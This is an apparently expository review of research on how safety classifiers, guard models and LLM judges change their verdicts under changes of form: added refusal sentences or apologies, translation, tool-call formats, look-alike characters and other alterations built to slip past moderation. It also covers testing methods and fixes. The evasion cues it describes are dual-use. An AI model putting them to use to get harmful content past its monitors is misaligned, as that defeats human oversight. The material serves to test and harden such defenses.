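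The guards' misclassification of altered answers as refusals explains some of the flips, but far from all of them. Feng and colleagues checked this with the five guards that give a separate verdict on whether an answer is a refusal. When a refusal sentence changed WildGuard's verdict on harm, it also changed its verdict on refusal 62% of the time, compared with only 19% for Qwen3Guard 8B.

### Apologies and model judges

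Apologies had a similar effect on the judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested. They used 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other sensitive subjects. In one test, they paired each answer with a copy that began with an apology. The two were equally safe, so the correct choice was a tie. In a more realistic test, they added the apology to all of one model's answers and measured how much more often a judge rated that model safer than its competitor.

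| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Shift in win rate against another model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The gap between the columns shows why an item's distance from the threshold matters. When two answers are otherwise identical, even a slight preference for apologies can decide every comparison. The first column therefore shows whether an apology affects the judge and in which direction, while the second shows how much the apology matters when there are real differences between the answers. A shift of 15 points is still large enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

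Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that the judges associate apologies with safety because models often apologise when they refuse. But they did not examine training data, and Command R's preference for the plain copy shows that the association doesn't have the same effect in every model. All eleven judges date from 2024 or earlier, so these effects may differ in size in current models.

In the same study, swapping the order of the two answers shifted win rates by up to 29 points in the realistic test, even though the swap can't have changed the meaning of either answer. The judges that agreed most with human raters were not consistently the least sensitive to apologies or order.

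### Probes on familiar and new data

A flip test changes the form and keeps the meaning. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) also did the reverse, which can expose shortcuts that a flip test misses. They trained simple classifiers on the last-token activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts.

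The probes caught between 0% and 43% of malicious prompts from other datasets. They correctly labelled 79% to 95% of new benign prompts, so their main failure was missing harm that looked different from the harm in training. Larger models gave no consistent advantage. The researchers then ran three experiments to find out what the probes had learned.

The first experiment replaced the probe with naive Bayes, a simple method that only counts words or short word sequences. It scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar datasets, and usually above 95%. Word counts are evidently enough to tell these datasets apart, so the probes' high scores don't prove that they detect harm. But this experiment alone can't show that the probes rely on word counts, because two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

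In the second, GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each malicious prompt with something harmless and kept the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased them to break the original pattern, accuracy rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. Both versions were harmless, so much of the difference must come from how the instructions were phrased.

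The third experiment used XSTest, a set of prompts by Röttger and other researchers that includes benign questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions. This suggests that the probes rely on vocabulary as well as the phrasing of instructions.

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one benign and one malicious dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each, so a probe could use any difference between the two datasets as a shortcut. Their experiments don't establish their conclusion that superficial learning is inherent to probing, because a probe trained on more varied data has less opportunity to rely on such shortcuts. The harmfulness direction that Aziz and colleagues computed from ten languages still ranked prompts well in many others.

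The poor results on new data could also come partly from a shift in the scores, like the one between languages. The study reports accuracy at a fixed threshold. The AUC would show whether the probes still ranked malicious prompts above benign ones.

*The Illusion of Intent* does report this measure for similar probes. Removing the lexical cues lowered it from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no information would score 0.5, the same as guessing. A value below 0.10 means that benign prompts outscored malicious ones in more than nine of ten pairs, so the remaining cues must have pointed to the wrong label.

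Wang and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether each prompt was safe. The models answered correctly on at least 96.5% of prompts in every dataset. The researchers take this as evidence that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. They may be right, but these results come from the original datasets, on which a classifier that only counts words also does well. A fairer comparison would test the models on the cleaned prompts and XSTest.

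### Alarming words and suspicious phrases

*Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha et al., 2025) reports that guard models often rely too heavily on keywords that happen to go with one label in the training data, and that their accuracy drops considerably when those words appear in different contexts. The identity terms discussed earlier are an example of this problem.

The size of the effect depends strongly on the training data. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained the same 304-million-parameter encoder on three datasets and tested each version on XSTest. The AEGIS2.0 version flagged 22.0% of the benign prompts, the ToxicChat version 11.2%, and the WildGuardMix version only 1.6%. The WildGuardMix version also had the highest F1, at 92.9, so it was still catching harmful prompts.

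This comparison isolates the effect of the training data better than the refusal study does, because the guard's design stays the same. It also shows that a dataset can prevent one shortcut and encourage another. Training on WildGuardMix produced the encoder least sensitive to alarming words, but also the guard most sensitive to refusals. The dataset's benign prompts presumably include many alarming words, whereas its refusals never come with harmful content. Calling a guard "robust" is therefore uninformative unless the tester says which cue it is robust to.

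Islam and Surdeanu's guard also marks words as unsafe, and the researchers tested the effect of hiding them. With the AEGIS2.0 version, hiding the top word lowered F1 on that dataset's own test from 87.8 to 66.1, and hiding three lowered it to 37.8. The verdict therefore depends on the marked words, so the explanations match the guard's behaviour. The result leaves open whether the words act as a shortcut, because hiding "kill" in a request to kill someone also removes much of the harm, and a classifier that responded only to the request's meaning would change its verdict too.

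Whole phrases can have the same effect as single words. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang and colleagues collected instructions that often appear in attacks where the harmful content is in a picture, such as a request for the steps of the activity shown. They paired these instructions with harmless pictures. The fifteen models they tested wrongly flagged an average of 46% of the resulting harmless pairs. For some of the models, the table compares this error rate with the share of real attacks they caught on MM-SafetyBench, one source of the phrases.

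| Model | Real attacks flagged | Harmless pairs flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 37% | 48 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 70% | 25% | 45 |
| OmniGuard 7B | 35% | 3% | 32 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 93% | 74% | 19 |
| MultiGuard | 100% | 84% | 16 |

The wording is similar in both columns, so the difference is a rough measure of how much the picture contributed to the verdict. MultiGuard, a small classifier that runs on another model's internal representations, much like a probe, caught every attack. But it also flagged most of the harmless pairs, so much of its success probably came from the phrases. OmniGuard had the lowest false alarm rate, between 2% and 9% across its two sizes and the picture, audio and video tests, partly because it flags less in general. It also missed about two-thirds of the real attacks.

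### Guards that barely flip

Some guards, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and the specialised StepGuard, gave stable verdicts in the tool-call test, which is evidence against the view that every classifier depends heavily on form. But stable verdicts are evidence against a shortcut only if the change would have disrupted it. In the AgentDojo tasks, the sign of harm is usually an attacker's instruction earlier in the agent's history, which Demirkiran and Ernstberger left unchanged. A guard that reacted to that instruction could give the same verdict however the action was written. AgentHarm is a better test because the action itself is harmful. On those tasks too, Gemini's flips exceeded the placebo rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Gemini could have relied on the user's request, which also reveals the harm and stayed the same, but the excess was still no more than 0.1 points when the request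 was hidden.

Stability under one change is also weak evidence of stability under another. GPT-4 Turbo was among the most capable models of its time and had the strongest preference for apologies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an earlier relative of the model that was steady across formats, flagged more than a third of the harmless pictures with suspicious instructions. Nobody seems to have tested whether added refusals change the verdicts of the guards that were steadiest in the tool-call study.

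### What needs internal analysis

With good controls, changing a text and recording the verdict can show whether a cue affects a classifier, in which direction and by how much, but not how the classifier computes the effect. A classifier might react to refusals because it has one mechanism for detecting them, or because many unrelated parts each respond to some of the wording. These two kinds of classifier could give the same verdicts on one test and different verdicts on the next.

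Feng and colleagues looked for the mechanism by switching off parts of the guards. They kept the weights fixed and gave a switch to each neuron and each attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens. An optimisation program then divided these components into a group that had to reproduce the guard's correct verdicts and a group that had to reproduce its errors on answers with an added refusal. They permanently removed the second group, which contained 0.7% to 8.6% of the components, depending on the guard.

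Across the seven treated guards, the average flip rate on the WildGuardMix test fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The program had learned only from refusals at the start of an answer, but flips from refusals in the middle and at the end also fell, so the same components seem to cause much of the effect wherever the refusal appears. The five guards that report refusals remained about as good at recognising real ones, with F1 changing by at most 2.1 points. This is stronger evidence than the flip rates alone that recognising a refusal and treating it as a sign of safety are partly separate processes.

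The evidence is stronger for WildGuard than for Llama Guard 3 1B. After the removal, Llama Guard 3 1B caught 77% of harmful answers, up from 64%, but its F1 fell slightly. These figures imply that its precision, the share of its flags that were right, dropped from about 70% to 56%. It had become more likely to flag any answer, and a lower threshold would also have prevented many flips. WildGuard's precision fell only from about 87% to 81%, while its flip rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. A general increase in flagging is less likely to explain that drop in flips.

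A low flip rate can also mean that the guard no longer works. When the researchers removed only neurons from WildGuard, refusals at the start of an answer flipped no verdicts, but the guard caught just 30% of harmful answers, so few correct verdicts were left to flip. They did not compare their results with removing the same number of components at random, which would show how much of the improvement depends on finding the right ones.

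Finding information inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it, either. A probe can show that activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in Khmer even though the model still answers the harmful ones. To show that a component matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the verdict changes, which requires access to the model's weights. Outside auditors of a commercial moderation service don't have that access, so they can establish which cues change its verdicts but not which components respond to those cues.

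## How developers test for invariance

Developers and outside auditors can follow the same procedure to test for invariance, because it requires only a classifier's verdicts.

### The procedure

1. Choose both benign and harmful items.
2. Define the allowed changes, such as one typo per sentence, before running the classifier.
3. Generate the variants with a program or a language model.
4. Check that each variant has the same correct label as its original.
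5. Make a placebo change, or submit the same items again, to get a baseline flip rate.
6. Compare the verdict on each variant with the verdict on its own original.
7. Report flips in each direction, separately for each kind of change and for benign and harmful items.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, followed nearly all of this procedure. They used the 1,220 AgentDojo actions from the earlier tool-call test, 868 of them benign and 352 harmful. This time they left the actions unchanged and translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They also reworded each request in English in six ways, to find out whether guards react to any new wording, and changed the spacing as a placebo. The 1,220 actions come from 58 requests, so the twelve changes required 696 rewrites.

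Testers who try many changes and report only those that caused flips will include some flips that happened by chance. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore registered their hypothesis and the first three languages in advance, and finalized the Swahili and Amharic translations before testing any guard on them. Of 77 combinations of guard and language, 39 had a statistically significant change in at least one error rate. With two error rates per combination and the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about seven or eight such combinations.

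Rewrites from a language model are more natural than those from a program, which makes only the kinds of change someone thought of, but they need more checking. In this study, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the translations under rules against changing names, dates, amounts and addresses, and two other models judged whether the task had stayed the same. A person then read all 580 rewrites in the original design, rejected none and repaired one. The Swahili and Amharic requests were checked less rigorously, by translating them back into English. This matters because some of the largest effects appeared in Amharic.

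*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* sets a stricter standard. It rewords a judge's safety policy but leaves the content being judged unchanged. Three people compared each rewritten policy with the original on six points, including scope, exceptions and the strength of obligations. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three agreed on all six points, and 97% passed at the first attempt.

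The table shows the change in error rates, in percentage points, for some of Demirkiran and Ernstberger's guards when the request was in Amharic instead of English.

| Guard | Benign actions flagged | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +3.6 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | −1.4 | −7.4 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | −3.8 | +1.7 |
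| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Nemotron 30B would raise false alarms for Amharic speakers, while Nemotron Nano 9B would miss more attacks. ShieldAgent flagged fewer benign actions and still caught at least as many harmful ones, so many of its changed verdicts were improvements.

The English rewordings had less effect than translation. With them, no general-purpose model's flip rate was more than 1.4 points above its placebo rate. For ShieldAgent, the least stable guard, the flip rate exceeded the placebo rate by an average of 3.5 points for English rewordings and 7.7 for translations.

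Gemini's perfect stability is weak evidence that it can judge requests in Amharic. When the researchers hid the request, Gemini gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons, so it evidently didn't need the request to judge these actions. Before treating stable verdicts as a success, a tester should remove the part of the input that the test varies and check that some verdicts change.

### Tests in which the verdict should change

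A classifier that ignores its input passes every invariance test. To catch this, testers also need changes that should affect the verdict. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made this distinction part of CheckList, a method for testing language software by its behaviour. CheckList has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers.
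- An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the output the same.
- A directional test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

With CheckList, testers draw up a table with test types as columns and abilities, such as handling negation or typos, as rows, then write tests for as many cells as they can. The table helps them notice combinations they might otherwise miss. In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

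Ribeiro and colleagues ran CheckList on commercial services that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed the verdict in 5.6% of cases for Microsoft's service, 10.2% for Google's and 10.4% for Amazon's. In one directional test, they added a negative sentence such as "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines. Google's score became noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases, compared with 0.8% for Microsoft's. The two services differed by less than 5 points on the typos but by almost 34 on the added sentences, which shows that services with similar invariance results can differ greatly on a directional test. These results date from 2019 and concern sentiment, so they aren't evidence about current safety filters.

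The study of safety policies used both kinds of test. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Of the 516 flips across five judges, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as expected under a more lenient policy. Rewrites that kept the meaning changed at most 7.6% of verdicts beyond the rate of random flips, averaged over three kinds of rewrite.

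For every judge, the lenient policy changed at least four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength and can't distinguish between them. Cosmetic changes do cause some errors, however. For example, moving a policy's exceptions to the front flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond the random rate.

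### Targeted tests with harmless look-alikes

HateCheck is a suite of functional tests, each for one ability. Röttger and colleagues collected 59 candidate abilities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They kept 29 for which they could write short cases with a clear label. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which resembles "I hate immigrants".

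The researchers generated most of the 3,901 cases from templates with a gap for the name of a group. Five people labelled each case. If fewer than four of them agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and all other cases from the same template, which left 3,728. The table shows the percentage of cases that three of the classifiers each labelled correctly in four of the tests.

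| Test | Correct label | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike of a group | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 |
| A hateful statement negated | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Hate with swear words | Hateful | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 |
| Swearing without hate | Harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |

Perspective wrongly flagged nearly every sentence that rejected a hateful idea, such as one saying that no member of a group deserves to die, but it rarely made that mistake with ordinary swearing. An overall accuracy figure would not have shown either pattern.

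HateCheck measures how often a classifier's verdict is right, not how often a new wording changes it. Developers also have to adapt its tests to each language. *Multilingual HateCheck* leaves out the tests on reclaimed slurs and on innocent words that look like slurs, because most of its ten languages have no direct equivalent. It also changes the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin.

### Metamorphic testing

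Labelling thousands of items by hand is expensive. Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking a relation between two outputs instead of comparing each output with a known answer. For example, a safety classifier should give a request and its paraphrase the same verdict. If the verdicts differ, at least one is wrong, so developers can find errors without labels, but the test can't detect cases where the classifier is wrong about both texts.

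*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) was an early application to text filters and is the text counterpart of the OASIS test for pictures. Three people read 2,000 messages from English and Chinese sources. They judged 1,476 to be toxic, of which 121 seemed to have been altered on purpose to avoid moderation. The researchers derived eleven relations from those 121 messages. Each relation is a rule that a toxic message should still count as toxic after a certain kind of alteration to its characters, words or surrounding sentences.

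A program altered messages that a company's software had already flagged, then counted how many of the altered versions the software missed. The share missed, called the error-finding rate, reached 83.9% for Google's Perspective, 51% for Baidu's software and 82.5% for Huawei's, according to the paper's abstract. The paper's detailed results give 52.2% for Baidu.

Each headline figure is the highest error rate for one kind of alteration and one kind of content. One of the eleven relations produced no errors in any of the software. For the other ten, Perspective's error rates ranged from 19% to 84% on abusive messages and from 8% to 52% on pornographic ones. The program could alter several words in a message, so some variants differed from the original by more than an ordinary typing error. People rated a sample of the variants for toxicity and gave an average of 4.51 out of 5, so most were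 evidently still toxic.

The design has two larger weaknesses. First, it includes no benign messages, so it can't show whether the software that missed the fewest abusive messages also raised the most false alarms. Second, every message started out flagged, so a verdict could change only to safe, and the study had no control to measure how many verdicts a trivial edit would have changed. Comparing the companies is also unwise, because each company's software was tested only on messages it had already flagged. Perspective had flagged 80% of the abusive messages it received, while Huawei's software had flagged only 39% of a different set.

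MTTM is now dated, because the companies have had years to change their software. Later work has made such tests easier to run on language models. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes how a review of 1,024 papers yielded 191 relations for language tasks. The researchers built 36 of them into a tool and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes the tool. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that the method finds 11% of failures that traditional testing misses. It also warns that some false alarms are unavoidable, even when a language model writes the variants.

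These tests cover tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering. For safety classifiers, the later tests on dialects, tool calls and languages described above, which include benign items and some kind of control, are more informative.

### Counting flips in pairs

Suppose a tester submits 1,000 benign requests and one variant of each, with these results:

| | Variant passes | Variant flagged |
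|---|---|---|
| Original passes | 910 | 40 |
| Original flagged | 10 | 40 |

Fifty verdicts changed, so the flip rate is 5%. The classifier wrongly flagged 50 originals (5%) and 80 variants (8%), so the false-positive rate rose by 3 percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether a net change of this size could easily be chance. It uses only the pairs that flipped. If the variants were no more likely to be flagged than the originals, a flip would be equally likely in either direction, and 50 flips should split roughly 25 to 25. With b flips to unsafe and c flips to safe, the statistic is

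(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 10)² / 50 = 18.

Chance produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 18 or more about once in 45,000 tests. The formula is unreliable for small numbers of flips, so Kim and colleagues used an exact calculation in their dialect study when there were fewer than 25 flips. With 8 flips to unsafe and 2 to safe, the same four-to-one ratio, the exact probability is about 11%, which is weak evidence.

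Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of the 3-point change is about 0.7 points if the tester analyses the pairs, but 1.1 points if they treat the originals and variants as unrelated samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for both cases and recommends publishing paired differences when comparing models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing, combined with averaging over repeated answers, can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

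If a placebo change flips 2% of the verdicts, subtracting this from the 5% flip rate leaves an excess of 3 points that the wording may explain. This excess equals the net change in false positives only by coincidence. If 25 verdicts had flipped in each direction, the net change and McNemar's statistic would both be zero, but the excess would still be 3 points.

A net figure therefore hides churn, meaning flips in opposite directions that cancel out. For example, when requests were in Amharic, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B changed 11.1% of its verdicts, or about 135 of 1,220. The changes in its error rates imply that about 76 of these flips went from safe to unsafe and 59 the other way, so it blocked only about 17 more actions. An operator who compared only error rates might conclude that the language made almost no difference. Random variation explains only some of the flips, since the guard's flip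 rate in Swahili and Amharic averaged 7.2 points above its placebo rate.

The study of safety policies shows how much the baseline matters. The researchers sent each judge the same prompt three times with random sampling turned off. The table compares the percentage of verdicts that differed between these runs with the percentage that changed under equivalent rewrites of the policy. The first column of figures is the sum of the other two.

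| Judge | Equivalent policy | Identical policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.7 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.9 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5 | 6.3 | −0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 3.6 |

Before the correction, the first three judges look about equally sensitive to wording. Afterwards, Gemini stands out as the most sensitive, and GPT-5.4-mini's excess is too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-5.6 Sol's negative figure means only that rewording had no measurable effect. GPT-5.4-mini is still a problem for an operator who needs consistent verdicts, but rewriting the policy more carefully won't solve it.

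Gemini often returned malformed output that a program can't read for the rewritten policies, so its result also depends on how the tester counts those cases. The excess is 7.6% if the tester leaves them out and 26.6% if each one counts as a flip. The right choice depends on how the product handles malformed output. If a system blocks an action whenever it can't read the verdict, a malformed answer to a benign case has the same effect as a false alarm.

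### Several variants of one request

Testers often write several variants of each request, but ten variants of one request provide less evidence than ten separate requests. Suppose the 1,000 pairs above came from 100 requests with ten paraphrases each. The 40 flips to unsafe could all come from four requests, and the 10 flips to safe from a fifth. The test would then have found only five requests whose verdicts change with rewording, four toward unsafe and one toward safe. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 38% of the time, so the statistic of 18 would not be good evidence that rewording favors unsafe verdicts.

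Real cases usually lie between full independence and this extreme. If each request has m variants and the correlation between the outcomes for two variants of the same request is r, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)r.

For ten variants and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the standard error is about 1.7 times the value calculated by ignoring the grouping. With a correlation of 1, it is 3.2 times that value. Errors of this size occur in practice. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing evaluation results, cites a finding that standard errors can more than triple when the analysis accounts for repeated answers to the same item.

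A common remedy is the clustered bootstrap. A program draws whole requests at random, with replacement, and includes all the variants of each one. It repeats this thousands of times, recalculating the flip rate each time, to measure how much the rate varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason.

Testers also have to choose the right group to resample when they estimate margins of error. Demirkiran and Ernstberger resampled whole trajectories, the records of an agent's work on a task. But their 589 trajectories share 58 requests, so each translated request affects about ten trajectories on average. One Turkish request raised the share of actions that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%, and a few long requests caused most of the changed verdicts. The reported margins of error are therefore probably too narrow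 for conclusions about new requests, and some of the 39 significant results might no longer be significant with resampling by request.

Grouping paraphrases by answer also affects the choice of headline figure. Pinneri and Louizos counted an answer as flipped if any of its paraphrases changed the verdict. If each paraphrase has an independent 2% chance of causing a flip, 2% of answers flip with one paraphrase and 18% with ten. Readers can compare studies that use different numbers of paraphrases only if the studies also report the average flip rate per paraphrase.

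Developers who use some variants for training have to keep all versions of a request together, in either the training data or the test data. Kim and colleagues did this when they trained their own filter, which could otherwise have learned a request's label from one dialect and appeared to generalise to another.

### What developers publish

Developers' reports on guard models usually give accuracy on benchmarks, often separately for each language. According to Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, hosted by NVIDIA, the model caught 69% of harmful outputs in English and 43% in the multilingual set in Meta's internal tests, with false-positive rates of 11% and 3%. This pattern could arise because the model has a higher effective threshold for flagging text in other languages, or because the multilingual set contains subtler harm. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the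 model's verdicts on the same outputs in two languages.

Meta's model card for the previous generation, on Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page, also compares performance across languages on an internal test. It reports results on XSTest too, whose harmless questions containing alarming words serve much the same purpose as HateCheck's harmless look-alikes.

Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* gives F1 scores for each of ten languages, and its smallest model scores 87.6 in English and 79.0 in Russian. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), also from Alibaba, covers English and multilingual benchmarks in strict and loose settings. Its average for English prompts uses the better setting for each benchmark. This gives the largest model 90.0, while the strict setting alone would average 86.2. The lower figure is more realistic because an operator has to choose one setting without knowing which will suit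 the next prompt.

OpenAI published multilingual results that describe how its gpt-oss-safeguard models behave as chatbots. The *gpt oss safeguard technical report* notes that these results don't directly assess how well the models classify content under a policy, which is their intended use. The African-language tests described earlier are closer to that use.

Outsiders also ran the paired tests of commercial services described earlier, including the dialect test of OpenAI's moderation endpoint and the tests that submitted edited pictures to Amazon, Google and OpenAI. These tests are independent, but an outsider usually can't tell whether the service changed between two runs. A developer can hold the version constant, read the raw scores and repeat the test before each release.

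Among developers' own reports, the one by Oblakov and colleagues comes closest to the procedure above, since it gives both error rates for each of eight alterations. It also discloses weaknesses that readers could not otherwise have found, such as that at least 27% of one Russian test set overlapped with the training data. The researchers kept another set of 156 requests untouched until the model was final, which guards against tuning the model to the test. All of those requests were attacks, so the set can't be used to measure false alarms. The report gives error rates for each alteration but doesn't count flips, so readers can't see churn. The company has not released the test sets, so nobody else can repeat the measurement.

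*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* proposes a standard form for reporting such results, called a Judge Card. It lists the excess flip rate, the direction of flips under a more lenient policy and the share of flips that occurred in clear-cut cases. It also lists the model version, the date, the number of repeated runs and how unreadable answers were handled, which another tester would need to repeat the work.

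The card's overall score, from 0 to 1, is less useful. The researchers chose its scale so that the worst result they observed would score about 0.03, so their finding that judges' scores differ by more than a factor of 20 partly reflects that choice. The score also falls as the share of flips on clear cases rises, however rare flips are. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.54 even though rewording had no measurable effect on it, and a judge whose single flip in 1,000 items fell on a clear case would score 0.

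## Ways to make classifiers steadier and what they cost

Developers can rewrite the input before the classifier reads it, retrain the classifier, change its threshold or replace it with a larger model. Each prevents some verdict changes, but most also lose information, cause new errors or slow the system down.

### Rewriting the input into one standard form

Canonicalization means rewriting an input into a standard form before classifying it. If two versions of a request become the same string, a deterministic classifier must give them the same score. The rewriting can also remove other differences between inputs, and which ones it removes is an open question.

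| Rewrite | What it makes identical | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-casing | "PAPER" and "paper" | "US" against "us", and shouting |
| Unicode composition (NFC) | "é" stored as one character or as "e" plus an accent | Almost nothing |
| Unicode compatibility (NFKC) | The same, plus variants such as full-width letters | Superscripts, so 10² becomes 102 |
| Removing accents | "résumé" and "resume" | Accents that distinguish words |
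| Spelling correction | "papre" and "paper" | Rare words that resemble common ones |
| Translation into English | One request in many languages | Tone and local connotations |
| Parsing a tool call | The JSON, Python and shell forms | How the agent meant to run the action |

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has normalization forms that remove differences most readers can't see. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of tokenizers, warns that one of these forms, NFKC, loses information. None of the forms merges look-alike letters from different alphabets, because Unicode treats them as separate characters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) therefore adds a hand-made table of look-alikes to its detector of AI-written text.

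*Baszta* (2026) provides the clearest measurement for a safety classifier, in this case a Polish one that gives each text several labels. Six kinds of alteration to 520 prompts lowered its macro F1 from 0.496 to 0.405 and flipped 8.7% of its label predictions. A canonicalizer that replaced look-alike letters, closed up spaced-out words and removed repeated characters recovered 6.9 of the roughly 9 lost points and cut the flips to 3.0%. The researchers wrote these rules after an earlier test had shown which alterations the classifier handled badly, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rules would work on alterations they had not anticipated. Canonicalization also can't raise accuracy above its level on clean text, which was low here.

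Rules that suit one language can damage text in another. Replacing Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters is harmless in Polish but would corrupt almost every sentence of ordinary Russian. *DeBERTa-ConPara*'s rules remove accents, which does little harm in English. But Kikuyu has the vowels ĩ and ũ as well as i and u. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a paper about speech recognition, explains that reducing Kikuyu text to plain English letters would erase contrasts between words.

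Spelling correction involves more guesswork. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), about robots that follow written commands, gives the example of a corrector whose vocabulary includes "pen" but not "pan", so it changes "put the pan on the tray" to "put the pen on the tray". In a safety filter, the same mistake could turn the name of an uncommon drug into an everyday word.

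*DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that its detector worked better when trained on raw text, with canonicalization only in use, even though the training data then didn't match what the detector later received. It reports that canonicalizing the training data too removed the altered examples from which the detector had been learning. A safety classifier may behave differently.

### Translating first

An operator who translates every request into English needs only an English classifier. Bansal and Mishra report that the larger version of CREST, the small multilingual encoder described earlier, had an F1 of 81.8 on IndicSafe, a set of prompts in Indian languages, and 84.9 on the English versions. These results suggest that translation brings a useful but modest gain of three points for a classifier that already supports those languages.

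Translation is least reliable in the languages where classifiers are weakest, as the African-language tests showed. Translation can also make a request sound milder. Bansal and Mishra told their translation model to avoid "over-cleansing", but they still warn that cultural cues may be lost.

Translating dialect into the standard language looks more promising. Kim and colleagues back-translated their dialect prompts to check them, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint nearly always gave the back-translations the same verdict as the originals. But a language model had written those dialect prompts, which probably made them easy for another model to reverse. Translation also adds a call to a large model for every request, and an operator could use that call to ask for the verdict instead.

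### Restoring an agent's action

For AI agents, Demirkiran and Ernstberger propose a parser of about forty lines that converts a Python or shell command back into JSON, the format developers use to train most guards. Four specialised guards produced more false positives when commands were in shell form, and the parser removes that increase. This is expected from the design, because the guard receives its original input again.

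The guarantee doesn't cover the messier scripts that real agents write. A parser that misreads a command is worse than no parser, because the guard then approves one action while the agent carries out another. A cautious operator would convert the parser's output back into a command, compare it with what the agent wrote, and send any mismatch to a guard that can read code.

### Training on altered copies

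Developers can also train the classifier on altered text instead of changing the input. Oblakov and colleagues did this for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the small Russian and English guard whose error rates on altered requests appear earlier. Of its 464,092 training examples, 38,729 are copies that a program altered in one of eight ways, such as random capitals or the wrong keyboard layout. Each copy keeps the label of its original. Where possible, the researchers also paired each harmful example with a benign one on the same subject.

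They altered both benign and harmful examples. If a developer altered 10% of the harmful examples but only 1% of the benign ones, an altered text in that data would have ten times the usual odds of being harmful. The guard could then lower its training loss by flagging anything garbled. It would miss fewer altered harmful texts in tests, but it would also block people who type badly. Altering the same share of both removes this cue, so the guard has to rely on other features.

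The published counts suggest that HiveTraceGuard-Pro's data is close to this balance for requests but not for replies. They combine the altered copies with 13,764 synthetic attack examples and benign counterparts. These added requests include 0.81 harmful ones for every benign one, compared with 0.72 among all requests, so the odds of harm are only about an eighth higher in the added group. For replies, the ratio is 1.68 in the added group and 0.70 overall, so the odds are about 2.4 times as high. The guard could therefore have learned to treat alterations in a reply as a sign of harm, but nobody has checked, because the test altered only requests.

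Oblakov and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on altered harmful text alone, so the case for altering both harmful and harmless text rests mainly on this reasoning. The refusal study provides indirect support, because a guard trained on one-sided examples of refusals learned to rely too heavily on refusals.

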